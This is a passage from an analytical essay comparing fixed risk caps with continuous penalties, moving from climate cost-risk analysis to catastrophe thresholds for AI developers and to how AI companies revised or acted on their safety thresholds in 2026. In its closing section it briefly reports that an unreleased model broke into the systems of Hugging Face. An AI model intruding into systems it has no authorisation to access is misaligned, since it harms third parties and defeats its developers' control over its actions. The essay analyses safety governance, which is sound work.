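If the planner starts on time and expects to learn nothing, the change makes little difference. Neubersch and colleagues found that the two methods gave similar policies until 2050. After that, the planner with the cap went back to fossil fuels to stop temperatures from falling further than the cap required. Cutting emissions cost the equivalent of 1.3% of consumption under the cap and 1.5% under the penalty.

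Even this gap seems to come mostly from an outdated climate module. Avakumović (2025), in *Beyond Cost-risk Analysis*, replaced it with one in which warming depends almost entirely on total emissions to date, and yearly emissions under the two policies then differed by at most 1.3%. Held had proved that the two policies should coincide under roughly these conditions if the important decisions come well before temperature peaks. Both rules then amount to choosing total emissions, and the calibration makes the two totals equal.

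The penalty becomes useful when we learn more about the climate. Neubersch and colleagues calculate that learning the true climate sensitivity in 2015 instead of 2075 would have been worth between 0.15% and 0.66% of consumption every year. The upper figure is about a third of the cost of cutting emissions. Held (2015) puts the value of perfect climate information at hundreds of billions of euros a year.

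Held, Neubersch and Roth (2020), in *Evaluating Delayed Climate Policy by Cost-Risk Analysis*, use the penalty to compare late starts, most of which miss the target. Putting off climate policy from 2010 to 2050 lowers the cost of cutting emissions from 1.49% of consumption to 0.36%, because the planner makes fewer cuts. But the total loss, including the penalty, rises from 3.55% to 7.25%. For any start after 2020, the best policy is to cut emissions as fast as the model allows, by 13.3% a year. (The model has no technology for removing carbon dioxide from the air.)

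The shape of the penalty hardly affects these recommendations, but it does affect the estimated loss from delay. If the penalty rises with the fourth power of temperature, the total loss from starting in 2050 is 9.22%. All these figures come from versions of MIND, although Khabbazan has since applied the method in another model, PRICE.

### What remains of the cap

The threshold's arbitrariness remains because the target still determines the weight, β. Someone who asks why the cap should be 34% and not 30% can now ask why β should have the value that 34% implies. Neubersch and colleagues accept that their method cannot make the target more objective. In their model, staying below 2.5 °C with 66% probability leads to the same policy as staying below 2 °C with 42% probability, so governments could have used either target to describe it.

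The calibration date also matters. Held and colleagues use 2010. Meeting the same target after a delay costs more, so a later calibration would generally give a heavier weight, if the target were still attainable.

The objection to sharpness is now much weaker, because a tiny overshoot brings only a tiny penalty. But the straight-line penalty still has a corner at 2 °C, since it is zero up to that point and then rises by the same amount with each further hundredth of a degree. Held observes that this corner tends to make temperatures cluster around 2 °C when the planner learns the true sensitivity.

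Calibration can also go badly wrong when extreme outcomes are too likely. Suppose warming equals climate sensitivity s times total emissions E. At the best policy, Held shows,

U′(E) = β × ∫ s p(s) ds

where p(s) is the probability density of s, and the integral covers every sensitivity high enough for E to cause more than 2 °C of warming. The left side is the benefit of emitting a little more, and the right side is the expected increase in the penalty. On one well-known estimate, p(s) falls only with the square of s, which makes the integral infinite. The weight that reproduces the target is then zero. If a later discovery ruled out the extreme sensitivities, the integral would become finite but the weight would still be zero, and the planner would respond to this good news by giving up on climate policy. One of Held's remedies is to stop counting additional warming beyond some extreme temperature.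 Nobody aiming for 2 °C cares whether the Earth ends up as hot as Venus or one degree hotter.

Settling on a trade-off also doesn't guarantee the outcome it was meant to produce. *Moving targets* (Gerlagh and Michielsen, 2015) models a series of regulators whose preferences made 450 parts per million of carbon dioxide the best limit in 2000. Each regulator leaves most of the emissions cuts to the next, and concentrations eventually peak at 570 parts per million.

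### Separating known damage from the rest

Cost-risk analysis treats the harm from warming as entirely unknown, but economists can now estimate some of it. Vito Avakumović and Benjamin Blanz have modified the method to include these estimates, as the University of Hamburg's *New Study Combines Target and Cost-Risk Trade-off based Approaches for Decision Making* (2026) reports. They subtract the estimated damage from economic output and multiply the old penalty by a number k between 0 and 1. They then adjust k until the best policy again meets the 2 °C target, this time with a probability of 65%.

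Their damage estimate covers farming, workers' productivity and health, and comes to about 3.7% of world output at 2 °C. Including it lowers k to 0.42, and they conclude that these damages explain 58% of the risk the target was meant to guard against. The remaining penalty may still have more than 42% of its former effect, because the effect is not proportional to k. Avakumović found that lowering k from 1 to 0.3 raised total emissions by just over 100 billion tonnes of carbon, while lowering it from 0.3 to zero added more than 200 billion.

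The same method can test the target against evidence. Avakumović calculated that damage of about 3.6% of output at 2 °C would justify the target with no extra penalty, assuming that damage grows with the square of warming. A published survey of damage estimates implies about 4%, which would justify keeping warming some 0.2 °C lower. If the survey is right, the target is too loose even without a penalty for unknown harms. Nobody could have learned this from the figures of 2 °C and 66% alone. As with the Dutch dikes, critics can now dispute a particular estimate of loss.

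### A catastrophe that either happens or does not

The AI developer's catastrophe has no equivalent of 2.1 °C. It kills 10 million people or it doesn't happen, so the penalty is β in one case and zero in the other. Averaged over the two, it is β times the probability of catastrophe, and the developer maximises

B(x) − βP(x)

This is an expected-value calculation with β as the loss. Calibrating β to the developer's cap, as in cost-risk analysis, sets it equal to the cap's Lagrange multiplier, which is the price the cap already implied. For the original project, that price is $200 trillion.

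The flat penalty that Neubersch and colleagues rejected is suitable here. Held notes that their objection assumes 2 °C is a precaution rather than a real threshold in nature. If passing 2 °C permanently destroyed something, there might be little reason to keep cutting emissions afterwards. The expected penalty also cannot become infinite, since a probability cannot exceed one.

The developer does gain a way to rank options that break the cap. Suppose it cannot recall an earlier release that carries a yearly risk of 3t, but could reduce the risk to 2t by paying for defences against misuse. Both risks exceed the cap, but at $200 trillion per catastrophe, the reduction is worth $20 billion a year, so the developer should buy the defences if they cost less than that.

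Choosing a case for the calibration is harder than it was for the climate, where governments had agreed on a single target for the whole planet. If the developer calibrated β to its second project, the price would be only $50 trillion, and at that price the risk of the original project would rise to 16 in 10,000. For some sets of releases, such as the three with a duality gap, no price leads to the same choice as the cap, so β cannot be calibrated to them.

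### A penalty that rises faster than probability

The developer might prefer to apply the penalty to the probability itself, charging nothing up to t and a fixed rate for each unit of risk above it. This looks more like the climate penalty, but the cap no longer determines the rate, because any rate of $200 trillion or more keeps the original project at exactly t. Risk below t also carries no penalty again.

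A smoother choice is a penalty proportional to some power of the probability. The table shows the risk, in units of 1 in 10,000, that the developer would choose under each penalty once it is calibrated to the original project.

| Rule | Project a quarter as productive | Original project | Project twice as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty proportional to P | 0.06 | 1 | 4 |
| Penalty proportional to P² | 0.40 | 1 | 1.59 |
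| Penalty proportional to P¹⁰ | 0.86 | 1 | 1.08 |
| Cap | 1 | 1 | 1 |

As the power rises, the rule changes gradually from expected value into a cap. The squared penalty looks like an attractive compromise. It satisfies continuity because it has no jump at any probability, and it makes the developer much less willing to take more risk for more money, which is what many people want from a cap.

But a penalty that raises risk to any power above one violates independence. Suppose a release would bring in $36 billion a year at a risk of 2t. This risk costs $40 billion under both the fixed price and the squared penalty, so the developer turns the release down. Now suppose the developer can toss a coin to decide whether to release. The average benefit is $18 billion and the risk is t. Under the fixed price, this risk costs $20 billion, so the developer still refuses. Under the squared penalty,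 it costs only $10 billion, so the developer accepts the coin toss despite having turned down the release itself.

The squared penalty also brings back the aversion to information. Suppose the release has an even chance of containing a hidden flaw, with a risk of 2t if it does and zero if it doesn't. Without a test, the average risk is t and the squared penalty is $10 billion, which leaves a gain of $26 billion. A free test would lead the developer to withhold the release half the time, reducing the average gain to $18 billion, so the developer would refuse it. Under the fixed price, the test raises the expected gain from $16 billion to $18 billion. Schmidt and colleagues looked for a non-linear trade-off between cost and probability that would still amount to maximising expected utility, but found no convincing one.

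The total penalty again depends on how the developer groups its decisions. A hundred releases at 0.1t each would incur squared penalties totaling $10 billion if the developer assessed them one by one, but about $1,000 billion if it assessed them together.

However steeply the climate penalty rises, it avoids these problems because it depends on the temperature in each possible outcome, and the formula then averages over outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A developer whose system might kill anywhere from a thousand to a billion people could likewise use a penalty that grows faster than the number of deaths. The developer could then set the penalty's weight for the whole range from a single cap, such as a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the probability of at least 10 million deaths.

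## Reasons to keep a sharp line in an arbitrary place

If a penalty replaces the cap, the developer weighs benefit against risk at every release. A defender of caps can reply that a company with a product to sell is the wrong party to keep doing this, and that it would be better to weigh benefit against risk once, when setting the cap, and then apply the cap to each release.

In a footnote, Koessler and colleagues distinguish between using a risk threshold and defining one. Safety guidance often states that benefits don't count once a risk is unacceptably high. Koessler and colleagues take this to apply to using a threshold, and say that people should always consider benefits when defining one.

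This defence concedes a lot. If the cap came from a trade-off, the exchange rate it implies is not a problem. The defence also doesn't require anyone to believe that a risk of 1.01t is much worse than a risk of 0.99t, where t is the cap of 1 in 10,000. The reasons for a sharp line have to come from the people who make the decisions.

### Weighing under pressure

Once a company has a risk estimate and a finished product, it has strong incentives to argue that the risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues think that a threshold fixed in advance can prevent this motivated reasoning. The threshold also ties the estimate to a decision, so a company can't commission an estimate and then ignore it.

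The earlier comparison of caps and prices shows how much this could matter. In that example, a project was equally likely to bring in $20 billion or $60 billion a year at a risk of 1 in 10,000, and a catastrophe would cost $200 trillion. Suppose commercial pressure leads the developer to exaggerate the benefit, or understate the loss or the risk, by the factor in the first column. The other columns give the true average gain, after expected losses, in billions of dollars a year.

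| Size of the error | Weighing each release | Cap, error about benefit or loss | Cap, error about risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 20 | 20 |
| 1.5 times | 18.8 | 20 | 19.0 |
| 2 times | 0 | 20 | 16.6 |
| 3 times | −75 | 20 | 9.3 |

The cap is the better rule once a developer misjudges benefit or loss by a factor of about 1.45. In this example, the risk chosen by a developer who weighs each release grows with the square of the error, so overestimating the benefit or underestimating the loss by a factor of 2 leads it to take four times the right risk. Under the cap, errors about benefit and loss have no effect, and a developer who estimates the risk at half its true level takes only twice the risk it intended.

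A regulator could also fix the price of a catastrophe in advance. This would stop the developer from understating the loss, but the developer could still exaggerate the benefit. Under a cap, the developer could distort only one number, the probability of catastrophe. This is a practical reason to prefer a cap to a price, whatever one thinks about the ethics of catastrophe.

Koessler and colleagues give three other arguments for risk thresholds:

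- They concern harm to society directly, whereas a limit on computing power or capabilities might catch harmless systems.
- They allow a company to hold different dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, to the same standard. (A company could also do this by comparing risk estimates without setting any threshold.)
- They leave companies free to find cheaper or better safety measures, so regulators don't lock in today's methods.

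Unlike these three, the argument from motivated reasoning requires a sharp line, because a developer who is allowed to exceed the cap slightly for a good enough reason will look for such reasons.

### Speed limits and focal points

Legal theorists have studied the same choice in general terms. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow compares a rule, such as a ban on driving faster than 55 miles per hour, with a standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before anyone acts, whereas a court settles the content of a standard afterwards. A rule takes more work to make, because somebody has to work out the right speed in advance, but it saves every driver and every court from having to work it out again. Rules are therefore most worthwhile for conduct that happens often.

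Suppose a study good enough to justify a cap costs $20 million, and weighing the risks and benefits of each release costs $1 million more than checking it against the cap. After 20 releases, the savings cover the cost of the study.

A speed limit of 55 miles per hour doesn't depend on 56 being much more dangerous, and nobody thinks it is. Many sharp legal lines like this are tolerable because little happens to people just beyond them. A driver slightly over the speed limit usually gets a small fine or none. A cap on the probability of catastrophe is harsher if it forbids a release that would save a million lives a year because the risk is slightly over the limit.

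Sharp lines can also help rivals coordinate. Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), calls a solution a focal point if people can converge on it because each expects the others to. AI developers might all prefer to limit their risks if the others do the same. They cannot easily check how a rival weighs benefits against risks, but they could agree on a round number. Whether they choose 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 9,000 might then matter little, as long as they all choose the same limit.

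Schelling's example of poison gas shows a limit to this argument. Countries at war could settle on using no gas, but "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and when. Zero is a much stronger focal point than any positive number, and 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 are plausible alternatives to 1 in 10,000. Rivals also need to see whether somebody has crossed the line, which is hard when the risk is a private estimate.

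### Some line, and this line

These arguments support having some line, but a defender of caps needs a separate argument for putting it at 1 in 10,000.

Political philosophers have a similar debate about how much is enough for a person to live on, or too much for a person to own. Critics ask why a small gain should matter much more when it lifts somebody over the line. Liam Shields, in *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism* (2012), answers that reaching the line need only change how quickly the reasons for helping a person weaken. A graph of the strength of those reasons would then have a corner at the line instead of a jump, like the climate penalty at 2 °C. Dick Timmer, in *Limitarianism: Pattern, Principle, or Presumption?* (2021), defends limits on wealth partly as a presumption, which holds unless there are substantive reasons against it. Such a limit can guide institutions without describing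 an ideal distribution, so it doesn't have to mark a point where something morally important suddenly changes.

An arbitrary choice within a justified range is harmless if every number in the range would do about equally well. If a catastrophe costs $200 trillion, the best cap for the developer's original project is 1 in 10,000, which gives a gain of $20 billion a year after expected losses. A cap of 1 in 9,000 would lower that gain by about $58 million, and a cap of 1 in 12,000 would lower it by about $152 million. Small changes hardly matter near the best cap because the extra benefit and extra expected loss almost cancel out. However, a cap of 1 in 1,000 would turn the gain into a loss of about $74 billion a year.

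The range itself still needs a justification. If a catastrophe would really cost $800 trillion, the best cap is 1 in 160,000. Loosening the cap from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 9,000 would then cost about $6.7 billion a year, more than 100 times as much as before. Someone who dismisses the difference between two nearby caps as trivial assumes that both are close to the right one.

The calculation also assumes that the developer can adjust its release smoothly. If it must either make the release or not, and the risk falls between two equally defensible caps, the arbitrary choice of cap decides whether the release happens. Age limits work the same way, but a 17-year-old who cannot vote this year can vote next year, and everyone waits the same time. The harm from a cap on risk can be permanent, because a patient may die when a release is blocked for being just over it.

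A company's choice of an arbitrary cap is harmless only if the company makes it before it knows which side of the line its product will fall on. Suppose a company sees an estimate of 1 in 9,500 for its product and then adopts a cap of 1 in 9,000. It can truthfully say that this cap is as reasonable as 1 in 10,000, but it has used its freedom to choose within the range to approve its own product.

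### When there is only one decision

Much of the argument for rules depends on using them repeatedly. The effort of setting a cap is easier to justify over many releases, and a cap that is too strict in some cases and too loose in others may do well on average. A developer facing a single decision, such as whether to release its most capable system for anyone to download, has no later cases to make up for a bad result.

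The argument from motivated reasoning still holds. The averages in the table above cover two ways one project might turn out, so a developer that expects to be under pressure has a reason to bind itself even for a single decision. If anything, the pressure will be greatest when the most money is at stake.

A case may arise that nobody considered when setting the cap, such as a release slightly over the cap that is the only way to stop a pandemic. The decision to set the cap did not take this benefit into account, so the reasoning behind it gives no reason to refuse the release. A defender of the cap can reply that a developer allowed to recognise exceptions would find far too many. That supports having somebody else recognise them, but it is a poor reason to allow none.

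Irreversibility is some reason for caution. A developer can usually release a system later, but cannot recall one that people have downloaded. Delay is also irreversible, however, for anyone who dies in the meantime. A developer could include the value of waiting in an ordinary comparison of benefits and risks, so irreversibility supports accepting less risk but not drawing a sharp line.

### Estimates that land just under the line

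Koessler and colleagues' main argument against relying on risk thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably. There are few past incidents to learn from, and nobody understands well how AI systems work or why they fail. The relevant information is split between companies, which know what their systems can do, and governments, which have the intelligence about who might misuse them. A general-purpose technology has more effects than anyone can foresee, so somebody has to decide which ones count. People also disagree about how much to value a life or the interests of future generations, though companies already settle such questions implicitly whenever they release a system.

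A threshold may also make the estimates worse. A company that cannot change the cap can still try to lower the estimate, and when the risk is very uncertain, it has many plausible estimates to choose from. Suppose a release has a true risk of 3t, and estimates have the errors described earlier, with about two-thirds of them within a factor of 3 of the truth. A single estimate has a 16% chance of falling under the cap. If the company commissions five independent estimates and reports the lowest, the chance rises to 58%, even if every assessor is honest.

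Pollution control provides good evidence of this problem. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues studied industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat that chose and paid their own auditors. The auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when true emissions were typically higher. In an experiment, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the plants reduced their pollution.

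A hard line encourages estimates just below it, but changing who pays the assessors can help a great deal. AI would be harder to police, because an inspector can measure a chimney's emissions again but cannot measure the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check companies' estimates or require outside assessors, and that each step of a risk go to a different assessor. For a biological attack, one person might estimate how much a system helps with acquiring a pathogen and another how much it helps with releasing it. An assessor who sees only one step will find it harder to aim for a total just under the cap.

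Because of these problems, they want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. For now, companies should mainly use capability thresholds, and use risk thresholds to help set them. If estimates improve, risk thresholds can play a larger part.

This advice is sensible, but it weakens the argument from motivated reasoning. Koessler and colleagues would let a company keep a capability threshold that seems to allow too much risk if the capability brings substantial benefits, or if there are good reasons to distrust the risk estimate. A company under pressure can easily believe either. Their better suggestion is that crossing a risk threshold should require the company to notify its board or a regulator, who might have the power to veto the release. The line then determines who weighs the benefits against the risk, and above it that is someone with less to gain from the release.

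### Leaving a margin for error

Another response to unreliable estimates is to require them to be well below the cap. With the same errors as before, suppose a regulator wants a release whose true risk is exactly t to have only a 5% chance of passing. On a bell curve, 5% of results fall more than 1.645 standard deviations below the centre. Since the standard deviation is ln 3 on a logarithmic scale, the estimate must be below t by a factor of

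e^(1.645 × ln 3) = 3^1.645 ≈ 6.1

The developer may therefore go ahead only if its estimate is below about 1 in 61,000.

The margin blocks nearly all very dangerous releases. A release with a true risk of 3t now has a 0.4% chance of passing, or 2% if the company picks the lowest of five estimates. But the margin also blocks many safer releases. A release with a true risk of t/3 passes 26% of the time instead of 84%, and one with a true risk of t/10 passes 67% instead of 98%.

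The line stays as sharp as before, but its place now also depends on the confidence level, which is a second arbitrary number. The factor would be about 4 at 90% confidence and about 13 at 99%, so this choice can move the line more than threefold. Koessler and colleagues recommend larger margins for more serious and less reversible harms. That is a reason to require more confidence for such harms, but it doesn't determine an exact level.

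A margin rewards better measurement. If the developer's typical error fell from a factor of 3 to a factor of 2, the required estimate would rise from 1 in 61,000 to about 1 in 31,000. Rounding down small probabilities had the opposite effect. But a developer could also gain by overstating the precision of its estimates, so a regulator would have to check the error as well as the estimate.

### When models reached the thresholds

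When Koessler and colleagues wrote in 2024, three AI companies had published policies with capability thresholds. By December 2025 nine had, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and eight companies had stated conditions for halting development. Models have since reached some of these thresholds, so there is now evidence about whether companies keep to thresholds they set themselves.

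Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, changed the lines in its safety policy in February 2026. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the old policy implied that the company would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable, although a footnote allowed exceptions if competitors lacked similar safeguards. The new version dropped the implied pause. It also removed the next threshold for automated AI research, a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic had promised that when it reached this threshold, it would explain how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. It kept only a higher threshold, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

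Anthropic gave two reasons for revising the policy. The first was that a company that slowed down alone might let less careful rivals take the lead. The second was that reaching a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. This second reason is another form of the problem of low estimates. Williams and Freund were at first mainly critical of losing the pause, but concluded that honesty about constraints was better than a commitment the company would not keep.

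Anthropic now reweighs benefits when it makes decisions. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), its risk reports explain whether it believes the benefits of training or releasing its models justify the risks. This is close to the opposite of setting a cap and applying it without reweighing the benefits.

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had reached the revised threshold for AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on its rate of progress and the models it expected to build, and did not think its newest released model had reached the threshold. Reaching it commits the company to security projects, closer monitoring and outside review, but not to a pause. A company may find it easier to admit crossing a line when less follows from doing so, though one case cannot establish that. Anthropic evidently did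 not need a binding promise in order to pause, since later in November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

OpenAI's experience gives more support to fixed thresholds. Its policy has a "Critical" level for cyberattack abilities, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached this level. It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Acting on a possibility is a kind of safety margin. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical level and would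 need stronger safeguards.

But OpenAI was also changing the policy. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training and a hold on the largest planned run of one kind of training. These measures came after the evidence about Astra and a separate incident in which another unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the same announcement, OpenAI promised to revise the framework containing the threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) linked the rewrite to models approaching or reaching the critical levels. The episode shows that a company may reconsider its rules just as they begin to apply, although OpenAI was not moving the line to let a model through, since the measures it announced at the time were stricter than before.

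All these thresholds concern capabilities, and crossing one mostly leads to extra safeguards. A probability cap that forbade a release altogether would burden a company more, so there would probably be more pressure to revise it.

### Who should set the cap

A company that sets its own cap can change it, which undermines the reason for having one. The company also has the wrong incentives when choosing the number. If the developer's owners would bear only a tenth of the $200 trillion loss from a catastrophe but receive all the benefit of the original project, the cap that suited them best would be 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000. No company could pay anything close to $20 trillion, so the real gap would be wider.

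Norway's petroleum regulations require operators to set their own risk acceptance criteria for major accidents. In 2012, Abrahamsen and Aven used expected utility theory to argue that authorities should set these criteria instead, because criteria that an industry sets for itself will not in general serve society as a whole. Koessler and colleagues take the same view of AI, arguing that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives when a company's activities endanger other people.

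Recent rules require companies to set thresholds but let them choose the numbers. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* explains that California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, describe their thresholds and comply with what they have written, so the state can hold a company to the limits it chose. The European Union's Code of Practice requires companies to define at least one measurable level of risk that the model has not reached, so that there is always a further threshold.

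*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) outlines a fuller division of labour. Developers would model how their systems could cause harm and estimate the risks, independent experts would audit the results, and regulators would compare them with preset limits before certifying a system for release. Developers could then neither change the limits nor have the final say on the estimates. Regulators would still need enough expertise to tell a careful estimate from one that merely suits the developer.

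A common limit would also ease the competitive pressure that Anthropic gave as a reason for abandoning its promises. Anthropic thinks the best arrangement is probably for third parties to judge all the leading developers' safety arguments, with countries aligning their requirements to avoid a race to the bottom. A company that decided against a release under such a system would know that its rivals had to meet the same limit.
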